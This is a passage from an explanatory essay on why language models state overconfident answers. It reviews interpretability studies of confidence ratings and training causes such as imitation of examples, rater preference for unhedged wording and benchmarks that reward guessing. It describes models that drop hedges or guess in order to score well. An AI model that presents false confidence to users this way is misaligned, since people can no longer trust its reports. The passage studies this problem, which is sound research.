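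The line break seems to store something closer to the rating itself than to the content of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by copying its activations from one question to another. Activations from an answer with a low rating lowered a high rating on the other question, and activations from an answer with a high rating raised a low one. Copying between questions with similar ratings caused much less change. If the activations held only the content of an unrelated answer, they shouldn't push the rating in a consistent direction.

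Finally, the researchers traced the route by blocking attention from one token position to another and measuring how often the first token of the rating changed. Some change is normal, since blocking an irrelevant connection changed about 10% of the ratings.

| Prompt | What the researchers blocked | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
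| Full | Final colon reading the line break | no effect beyond the control |
| Full | All later tokens reading the line break | 20% |
| Full | All later tokens reading the answer | 70% |
| Full | The same, except that the line break could still read the answer | 40% |
| Short | Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | Final colon reading the line break | about 21% |
| Short | Line break reading the answer | about 20% |

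The model evidently doesn't assess the answer from scratch at the final colon. With the full prompt, it doesn't need a direct connection from the line break to the colon either. The researchers suggest that the information can travel through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions in between. They therefore wrote a short prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9, and with this prompt the direct connection mattered.

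Kumaran and colleagues regard cached retrieval as the main route but not the only one. The 40% in the table makes even this claim somewhat uncertain, because many ratings still changed when the line break was the only later position that could attend to the answer. Tokens in the instructions may therefore gather evidence directly from the answer, which would be a form of just-in-time assessment at places other than the final colon.

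Similar experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics problems and on MMLU also found that the token after the answer was important. In Magistral Small 24B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, copying activations at this position changed the ratings, but erasing them had no more effect than the control. The written reasoning contained much of the same information, so the model could probably retrieve it from there at the final colon.

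### What the stored assessment contains

The stored assessment might just summarize how probable the answer's tokens were. To test this, the researchers fitted regressions to predict Gemma's ratings and compared how much of the variation in ratings each one explained ($R^2$). Six summaries of the token probabilities, including their average and minimum, explained 10%. The activations at the line break explained another 38% when added to the regression.

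For comparison, when Gemma rated the same answers twice, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63, so even one set accounts for only 40% of the variation in the other. The 38% also depends on how the researchers fitted the regression. In another analysis with a different setting, the activations at the line break alone accounted for about 75%. Both results suggest that Gemma's stated confidence is more than a report of its token probabilities.

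Despite the extra information in them, Gemma's ratings predicted correctness less well than the average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). That information could include things that have little to do with being right, such as a tendency to rate answers on some topics more highly.

The strongest version of premise 3 is therefore wrong for Gemma, because its ratings depend on an assessment of the answer. The experiments trace part of the route from that assessment to the stated rating. A weaker version of the premise could still be true if the network also contains better information about correctness that doesn't take this route.

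### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar argue for the weaker version. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, mathematics problems under two prompts. One asked only for a solution, and the other asked only for the model's estimate of its chance of finding one. For each prompt, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. The first probe predicted how often the model solved the problem in 50 attempts, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share. The second probe predicted the stated confidence. On new problems, the $R^2$ was 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence.

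Each probe has a vector of weights, $w_a$ for accuracy and $w_c$ for stated confidence. Miao and Ungar compared the two with the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(w_a, w_c) = \frac{w_a \cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02 in size, so the weights were about as different as unrelated vectors would be.

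However, orthogonal weights don't necessarily mean unrelated outputs. Suppose a network has only two activations, with these values on five questions:

| Question | Activation 1 | Activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

The accuracy probe reads only activation 1, so its weights are (1, 0). The confidence probe reads only activation 2, so its weights are (0, 1). The cosine between the two weight vectors is 0, but the probes' outputs tend to rise together. Both columns have a mean of 3. After we subtract the mean from each value, the products of the paired values sum to 9 and the squares in each column sum to 10, so the correlation between the outputs is 9/10 = 0.9.

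In general, the correlation between the outputs of two linear probes is

$$\frac{w_a^{\top}\Sigma\, w_c}{\sqrt{(w_a^{\top}\Sigma\, w_a)(w_c^{\top}\Sigma\, w_c)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The cosine leaves $\Sigma$ out. The two measures agree when all activations vary equally and independently, but in real networks they don't.

Miao and Ungar anticipated a version of this objection. In an appendix, they found ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence, then looked for the combinations from each set whose outputs correlated most strongly. That correlation was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers and peaked at 0.40, far below the 0.9 in the example. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with at least 96% of its $R^2$, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with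 72% to 96%. So the readings of accuracy and stated confidence are weakly related in this model.

This was partly to be expected, because if a model's ratings hardly follow its accuracy, a good probe for ratings and a good probe for accuracy can't agree closely. The probing results also show that a single direction can predict accuracy fairly well in a model whose stated confidence seems to use little of that information.

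### Solving and rating in one prompt

Miao and Ungar also report that the relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions can reverse. For this comparison they used a different kind of direction, the average activations for high values minus the average for low values. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine between the two directions peaked at +0.26, at layer 21. When it asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine was negative in every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15, so the activations associated with high ratings partly resembled those associated with low accuracy.

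They call this the "reasoning contamination effect". They suggest that the network treats signs of effort on a hard problem as signs of engagement, which raises its confidence. But the combined prompt has the model give its rating before its solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The reversal might reflect preparation for solving the problem, or the different wording of the prompt.

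The +0.26 and −0.63 also can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.04, because that came from the weights of trained probes. The five questions above show how much the two methods can differ. D and E have the highest values on both activations, and A and B have the lowest. D and E average (4.5, 4.5) and A and B average (1.5, 1.5), so the difference is (3, 3) for both probes. These directions have a cosine of 1, while the probe weights have a cosine of 0.

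A more direct test would compare the ratings themselves with accuracy under the combined prompt. If the reversal affects behavior, the model should tend to rate itself higher on problems it fails than on problems it solves.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Kumaran and colleagues describe a confidence rating based on an assessment of the answer, while Miao and Ungar describe one that hardly uses the network's internal information about accuracy. Differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained model, rate answers already in the prompt, and measured correctness by whether each answer was right. Miao and Ungar had Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller base model, rate its chance of solving problems it hadn't attempted, and measured correctness as its success rate over 50 attempts.

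The position of the activations may matter most. In Gemma, steering at the colon before the answer did not affect the later confidence rating. The accuracy probe for Qwen2.5-7B used activations from a comparable position, at the end of the prompt, before any solution. A network could encode useful information at that position about its chance of answering correctly, then compute its rating from something else.

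The two findings are compatible because a model can assess its answer before anyone asks for a rating, and that assessment can still leave out much of the available information about accuracy. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 is consistent with this, since its ratings predict correctness to some extent, but less well than its token probabilities do.

To settle the question, researchers could train both probes at the line break in a single model and measure the correlation between their outputs. They could then steer along the accuracy direction to see whether the rating changes. Kumaran and colleagues decoded both correctness and stated confidence at this position, but they didn't compare the two directions. Miao and Ungar acknowledge that the near-zero cosine may not hold in larger models.

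### Components that push ratings up

Neither account explains why so many ratings are too high. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of the network responsible. They asked post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B to answer a question and then rate the answer from 0 to 99. At the position just before the rating, they measured the model's preference for high numbers as

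$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal H} s_c - \frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal L} s_c$$

where $s_c$ is the score the network gives to the first token of the number $c$, $\mathcal H$ contains six numbers from 70 to 99, and $\mathcal L$ contains six from 0 to 30. This quantity changes smoothly with the activations, so the researchers could use its gradient to estimate how much each connection in the network contributes to it.

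They began with wrong answers that the model had rated highly. In each conversation, they replaced the wrong answer with the right one and kept only the cases in which this sharply reduced the model's preference for high numbers. They then looked for the connections responsible for the drop. Only 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect, and disabling them removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions.

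It seems odd that the right answer should lower confidence. One of the questions asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect". The researchers tried four replacements: "politician", which is correct, "political leader", "priest" and "board game". Across such cases, the four kinds of replacement reduced $L$ by similar amounts:

| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Average change in $L$ |
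|---|---|
| The right answer | −8.50 |
| The right answer in other words | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | −8.68 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components support confidence in the answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is true. This seems right for the cases they studied, but the model had answered all these questions wrongly. It may have lacked the information to answer them, and "politician" may have had no more support in the network than "priest". The researchers also left out the cases in which the right answer increased confidence, and a separate analysis of those cases found none of the same top ten components. To show more generally that stated confidence does not depend on correctness, they would need to repeat the replacements on questions the model usually gets right.

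They also compared the components behind the rating with those behind the answer, and only three of the ten most important were the same. Teplica and colleagues had found that largely the same parts of a network produce an answer and the signal of whether it is right, so one might expect more overlap if the rating relied heavily on that signal. This evidence is indirect, though, because later components could use the signal without helping to produce the answer.

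Changing the ten most important components improved calibration a lot. The researchers calculated the average difference in these components' activations between the original wrong answers and the replacements, then subtracted a fraction of it whenever the model rated an answer. The table compares the fraction that worked best with Platt scaling, a standard correction of the stated numbers fitted to answers marked right or wrong.

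| Model and questions | ECE, original ratings | ECE, best steering | ECE, Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Platt scaling did better in every row, even though the steering results use whichever strength scored best. Zhao and colleagues treat the improvement from steering mainly as further evidence that these components inflate the ratings, and they don't claim to have a better calibration method.

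A lower ECE also doesn't show that the ratings had become more closely connected to the internal signal, because a model could achieve it by lowering all its ratings by about the same amount. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts, completely overwriting the ten components in Llama 3.2 3B reduced the ECE to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. Milder steering gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The Brier score also depends on how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, so the stronger intervention probably erased some useful differences between the ratings. The study doesn't report AUROC, which measures this separation directly.

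### Hedges and refusals compared with numbers

A model can express the same uncertainty in one kind of output but not in another. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* compared hedges, abstention and ratings from 1 to 5 in Qwen3-4B, using stories that either settle a yes-or-no question or leave it open. When the story settled the question, the model consistently and correctly expressed certainty. When the story left it open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it could hedge, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a rating.

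The last figure may exaggerate the problem. The study counted only the top rating of 5 as certain, and the model gave its rating without first writing an answer. A 5 might express confidence in a correct judgment that the question was unanswerable. The instructions refer to confidence in the answer, which doesn't exclude this reading.

The study also used transcoders, which approximate part of a layer's computation with many features, only a few of which are active at once. It selected 20 features that were more active in uncertain stories and made words such as "might" more likely. Suppressing these features on stories that the model had handled correctly reduced appropriate hedging from 99% to zero. Suppressing 20 features associated with certainty had no effect, and the model still answered with certainty.

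This suggests that Qwen3-4B asserts by default and that a small set of features has to override that default. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the opposite default, a "can't answer" response that familiar names suppress. The two results come from different models and tasks, so neither default is likely to be general.

Strengthening the 20 uncertainty features affected whether the model hedged or said "I don't know" much more than it affected the model's confidence ratings. It corrected 32 of 34 errors in which the model should have hedged. It also turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know", even though the study had selected the features for their effect on hedges. But it lowered only one of 241 unjustified ratings of 5. The model already gave that rating an average probability of 95%, and strengthening the features barely changed that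 probability.

Premise 3 therefore describes Qwen3-4B's numerical ratings much better than its hedges. A user who wants to know whether the model is uncertain might learn more from its wording than from a score. However, the uncertainty here came from missing information in a story, and uncertainty about the model's own factual knowledge might reach its output through a different mechanism.

### Which internal content a model can put into words

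A network may use information that it can't readily report. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) studies this difference, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its method finds, for each word or word piece in the vocabulary, the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. It starts from the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the last layer:

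$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in a thousand texts, so it reflects how an activation tends to affect the model's output, not just its effect in one sentence. Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that turns the last layer into token scores gives one direction per token. The study uses "J-space" to mean the content that a few of these directions can describe.

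In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The J-space part of the activations for a concept contained only 6% to 7% of their variation. Yet when the researchers replaced this part with that of another concept in the same category, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest, which contained over 90% of the variation, had this effect in only 5% of trials. The model may therefore be unable to report a concept that can be decoded from its activations.

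The experiments on line length are more relevant to uncertainty. When the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but no numbers for the length appeared in the J-space. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and it answered "46". Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65". The same change did not affect where the model broke its lines. So the model used the length in both tasks, but only put it into a reportable form when the task required it.

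A signal of being wrong might similarly influence whether the model declines to answer without entering the part of the activations that the model can describe. This would fit Gemma 2 2B, where the direction for unknown names controlled refusals but barely affected what the model said about knowing a name. If so, an ordinary answer would show no sign of the signal, but asking for a rating might lead the model to express some of it.

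This is an extrapolation, because the experiments on verbal report used concepts such as sports and line lengths, not the model's confidence in an answer. One could test it by checking whether words such as "unsure" or "wrong" appear in the J-space while a model writes a false answer, and whether removing them changes its later confidence rating. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the method finds only content that corresponds to single tokens, and a 60% chance of being right may not correspond to a single token.

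## Why training can leave the signal and the words unconnected

The experiments on Gemma and Qwen examined networks that had already been trained. Premise 4 attributes the gap between the networks' internal signals and their words to that training. Each stage of training could produce confident wrong answers for a different reason, and some of these reasons have much better evidence than others.

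### Learning to predict other people's doubt

The first stage of training penalizes the network by $-\ln p$ for each token, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Nakkiran and colleagues argued that this pushes its token probabilities towards calibration. But the same penalty applies to "I'm not sure" as to any other words. The network minimizes its average penalty by giving that phrase a probability equal to the share of writers who use it at such a point in a text, and writers use it when they have doubts themselves. Someone who has forgotten the capital of Australia may hedge in a forum post that the network could have completed correctly. An encyclopedia gives the founding date of an obscure village without a hedge because the editor looked it up.

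A network with calibrated probabilities can therefore still produce a confident falsehood. Suppose it has never seen a certain person's birthday and is given text that ends in "was born on". Documents almost always continue with a date, so a calibrated network gives each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.27%. This even spread reflects the network's ignorance, but a program that samples from it will write a single date as if it were a fact, and that date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

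Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala made a theorem out of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they proved that with a probability of at least 99% the error rate of a base model satisfies

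$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, $|E|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if a sample contains many things exactly once, the population probably contains many more that the sample missed. With a hundred million training examples and an $\text{sr}$ of 20%, the bound is about 18% minus $\delta$.

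The last term matters because a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would predict real text very badly, so its $\delta$ would be large. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that assistants must invent facts, since post-training can move a model away from the distribution of its training text. It explains why a base model makes false statements, but not why those statements lack hedges.

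Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, looked for a connection between uncertainty and wording in models that had been through only this first stage. They trained a small model, with 318 million parameters, from scratch on Classical Chinese, the literary language that Chinese authors used until the early 20th century. They then gave it 92 statements of each of three kinds and measured their perplexity,

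$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$th of $n$ tokens. A perplexity of 31 is equivalent to a choice between 31 equally likely tokens at each step.

| Statement | Example | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real event | Huo Qubing marched from Longxi | 31.3 |
| Invented event | Emperor Taizong ordered Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire | 74.7 |
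| Real event with an invented detail | Su Shi passed the imperial examination and presented the art of flying | 132.8 |

During training, the perplexity of invented events rose from 1.21 to 1.50 times that of real ones, although this comparison used only three statements of each kind. But the model's answers did not express uncertainty more often. The researchers counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of" at seven points during training. For questions outside the model's training material, the share of answers with such a phrase stayed between about 2% and 8%, with no upward trend.

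The phrases were more common on familiar kinds of question, at 8.3% compared with 3.5% on unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues trace this to a courtly formula the model learned from old texts, "This foolish minister does not know", which speakers use before giving a detailed and confident answer. However, the seven measurements come from one training run and aren't independent, so they call the difference suggestive.

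They also tested seven older English and Japanese models with up to 1.56 billion parameters. Perplexity separated real from invented history in six of the eight models, but none of the eight hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. When asked to complete a sentence about the population of Mars, GPT-2 XL wrote "6.6 billion people". However, the hedging test for the English models had only 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions and relied on keywords, so it could easily have missed a modest connection. The perplexity of a prompt is also a rather indirect signal, because it measures how surprising the question is rather than whether the answer will be right.

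Chen and colleagues conclude that models need explicit training, for example with RLHF, to admit ignorance. Their study supports the claim that small models don't learn this from text alone, but it can't show what would teach them, because none of the models tested had post-training. Larger base models may not need much extra training, since the one that Kadavath and colleagues tested judged its own answers reasonably well when given 20 solved examples in the prompt.

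### Imitating someone who knows more

Post-training usually starts by training the model to imitate written answers. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, John Schulman argued that the effect of such an answer depends on what the network has already learned. If the network has learned that *Star Wars* is science fiction, an example that asks for the film's genre trains it to give answers it has learned. But if it has learned nothing about *Solo*, an example that asks for the name of the film about Han Solo trains it to produce a title anyway.

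According to The Decoder, Schulman also warned that incorrect answers in the examples can teach a network to withhold information. For example, a writer might reply "I don't know" to a question the network could have answered. The people who write the examples can't see what the network has learned, so they can't easily avoid either mistake. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained on a larger model's answers, because the larger model has learned more.

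Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, cite Schulman and, from 2021, Leo Gao among those who had proposed that such examples encourage invention. The argument applies to any imitation of someone who has information that the imitator lacks. If $h$ is the missing information and $x$ is the answer, the best prediction of what the writer will say is

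$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this is the same as picking a value of $h$ at random, with the probabilities the model assigns, and then answering as firmly as a writer who had looked it up. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that an event happened in 1997 and 40% that it happened in 1998, and the writers of the examples always check the year and state it plainly. The model that imitates them best will answer "1997" 60% of the time and "1998" 40% of the time, and never hedge. The uncertainty remains in the token probabilities but not in the wording. This would fit Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that the version of Mistral 7B trained on example conversations was fairly well calibrated across repeated samples.

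Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a model learns from examples it can't answer. They expected it to fall back on a single "blind guess", the distribution of responses that minimizes the total training loss on those examples:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

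Here $s_i$ is the written answer (or, in reinforcement learning, the reward rule) for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. When the model learns from written answers, the blind guess is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples.

In one experiment, researchers measured how unfamiliar a trivia question was to the base version of Llama 2 7B by counting the wrong answers among 12 samples. They then trained three versions of the model on the same task with different target answers.

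| Target answers in training | Response as new questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The right answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the right answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| As many "I don't know" answers, but unrelated to familiarity | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar questions |

A multiple-choice experiment showed the same effect more clearly. The researchers made B the target answer for half of the unfamiliar training questions and C for the other half. On new questions that the model couldn't answer, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

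This is the best experimental support for Schulman's argument. Only the target answers differed in training, and the responses to unfamiliar questions changed to match them. The last version in the table also supports the part about withholding, because it declined familiar questions as readily as unfamiliar ones. One version learned to decline the right questions, so the network must have had, or quickly developed, some way to tell which questions were unfamiliar. The version that invented answers started from the same network. However, Kang and colleagues trained this 2023 model to give short answers on a single task, while an assistant is trained on a far wider range of examples.

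### New facts and old knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied the related risk that unfamiliar facts in the training examples make a model worse at using facts it already has. They trained PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts across ten different prompts.

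The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data. When training stopped there, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set barely changed the result. After 50 passes, when the model had learned every example, the unknown facts did severe damage. A version trained only on unknown facts got 37.5% of the test questions right at the earlier point and 25.8% at the later one. On questions that the base model had always answered correctly by default, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

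A regression over all the training runs gave

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

where $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half of the set consists of unknown facts, learning all of them costs about four percentage points. The regression explained 86% of the variation in accuracy.

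Gekhman and colleagues found a slightly different problem from the one Schulman describes. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions the model had been able to answer before, whereas Schulman's argument is about questions the model can't answer. The study also used accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination and did not measure whether the model expressed doubt, so it does not prove that unfamiliar examples teach models to make things up, although people often cite it as proof.

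Another mechanism could explain that fall. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. These answers could displace correct ones even if the model hasn't learned a general habit of making things up. The paper also criticizes earlier studies for mixing several types of knowledge in the training data, which makes it hard to tell where the damage comes from.

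Gekhman and colleagues also found a drawback to the obvious remedy of training only on facts the model certainly knows. At the best stopping point, a version trained on the most reliably known facts scored 40.5%, while one trained on facts the model got right only some of the time scored 43.6%. Training on these less certain facts apparently helped the model use what it partly knew.

### Raters who prefer a confident answer

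Many developers next train the model on people's preferences. A reward model, usually another language model, learns to predict which of two answers a rater would choose, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Schulman said this relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Raters often lack the information to check a claim, which leaves tone as one of the few things they can judge.

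A small preference would be enough. Reward models commonly treat the chance that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\bigl(r(a) - r(b)\bigr)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Suppose raters see the same unverifiable claim with and without a hedge, and choose the plain version 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to give the plain version an extra $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. The assistant can collect this by dropping the hedge whether or not the claim is true. Ratings also record only which answer is better and not by how much, so a confident error may lose no more than a slightly clumsy answer does. The Decoder reports that Schulman saw this as an obstacle to teaching a model when to express uncertainty.

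According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that the preference data developers use in post-training is biased against hedged text, and that deployed models tend not to express uncertainty even when they are wrong. The bias could explain the models' behavior, but these findings don't establish that it does, because deployed models have also learned to imitate confident written answers. A better test would train copies of one model on preference data with and without the bias, then compare how often they hedge on wrong answers.

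Nakkiran and colleagues found that Mistral 7B was badly calibrated after DPO, which comes fairly close to this. But they measured how often sampled answers agreed, not how the model worded them, and training on preferences may make a model's answers less varied even if the raters don't prefer confident ones.

Kalai and colleagues list two forms of preference training, RLHF and DPO, among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. After this training, a model could have fewer false beliefs but also hedge less on those that remain, which would make them harder for a user to notice. A preference for confident wording is a plausible cause of missing hedges, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of unfamiliar examples.

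### Tests that reward a guess

A model may also score better if it ignores good information about its own errors. Kalai and colleagues compare this with students who guess in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-c) = p(1+c) - c$$

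Answering pays only if this is above zero, so the chance of being right has to exceed

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty $c$ for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula yields 3.)

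When wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. Most benchmarks work like this. Of ten widely used ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a 1-to-10 scale, but admitting ignorance may still score lower than a passable answer with invented details.

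Kang and colleagues showed that using such a scheme directly as the reward in reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior. They scored Llama 2 7B's answers 2 if right and −3 if wrong. In one version, abstaining also scored −3, so guessing could never score lower than abstaining, and the model guessed more often as questions became less familiar. In the other, abstaining scored 0, so answering was worthwhile only above a 60% chance of being right, and the model abstained more often as questions became less familiar.

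Benchmarks usually affect models less directly than this. OpenAI accepts in *Why language models hallucinate*, its post about the paper, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, training methods and final models, so the scores shape behavior even if no model trains on them. That is reasonable, but it is a claim about decisions inside companies, and Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

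A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested four leading models of late 2025 on the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. It also tested a safeguard in which the model answered twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they disagreed. With the safeguard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to 9% of all questions, down from about 28%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard, even though it raised every model's score when errors carried a penalty of 1.

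This shows that the incentive exists, but not how often developers act on it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With the rule in the prompt, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, though, the safeguard worked differently, having the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

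Kalai and colleagues argue that greater accuracy will not eliminate the problem, because some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will always be unanswerable. They also argue that the existing benchmarks for hallucination have little effect, because there are few of them and many other tests reward guessing. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold.

Kalai and colleagues' account also explains guesses better than it explains a confident tone. Binary grading gives a model a reason to answer "1997" instead of "I don't know", but if the grader checks only the year, "probably 1997, but I'm not sure" gets the same score as "1997". They say that binary tests give no credit for expressing uncertainty, which is true if the grader treats a hedged answer as an abstention. They also acknowledge that future tests should handle phrases such as "I would guess". Grading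 also can't be the only reason for bad confidence ratings, because some base models gave them before any post-training.

An incentive to guess doesn't necessarily disconnect a model's answers from its confidence either, because it could teach the model to answer even when its confidence is very low. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question.

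## Teaching a model to admit ignorance by example

Kang and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 7B that said "I don't know" mainly to unfamiliar questions, so the right examples can teach a model to decline. Premise 5 is the stronger claim that this takes little training because the internal signal already exists. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy says "just a few examples" of admitted ignorance give a model the chance to connect its refusals to the presumed uncertainty neuron. His main illustration is Meta's work on Llama 3.

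### How Meta made the refusals for Llama 3

Meta's paper on these models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), adopts the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" and not add knowledge. Its procedure uses Llama 3 at almost every step:

1. Take a passage from the text of the first training stage.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
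4. Have Llama 3 check the answers against the passage.
5. Have Llama 3 judge whether the answers are informative.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal, which becomes a training example.

Step 5 presumably separates invented facts from vague replies, which don't mislead anyone.

Karpathy demonstrated a simplified version with Mistral 7B and an article about the ice hockey goaltender Dominik Hašek. When he asked which team Hašek played for, the model gave the article's answer, "Buffalo Sabres", three times, so this question needs no refusal. He then asked how many Stanley Cups Hašek had won. The model never gave the right answer, two, and said four in one attempt and none in another. A developer would add this question to the training set with a reply such as "I'm sorry, I don't know".

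The labels have to be specific to the model, so a developer can't simply reuse one model's refusals for another. ChatGPT answered the Stanley Cup question correctly from memory, so training it on the refusal that suits Mistral 7B would teach it to withhold a fact it can recall, which is the mistake Schulman warned about.

The number of attempts also matters. If a model has a chance $p$ of answering correctly each time, the chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail is

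$$(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a $p = 0.3$ chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, the chance that it gets every attempt wrong is 34% for three attempts and 3% for ten. A procedure with few attempts will therefore label many partly learned facts as unknown.

Llama 3 checks the answers against a passage, so the procedure can also produce refusals for errors that the model repeats every time, even if nothing in its activations indicates doubt. For these errors, training has to do more than connect an existing uncertainty signal to the answer.

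Karpathy says the procedure "roughly fixes the issue", but Meta's description of it doesn't include the number of refusals or a measurement of their effect. So the evidence for premise 5 has to come from other studies.

### Refusals, warnings and numbers

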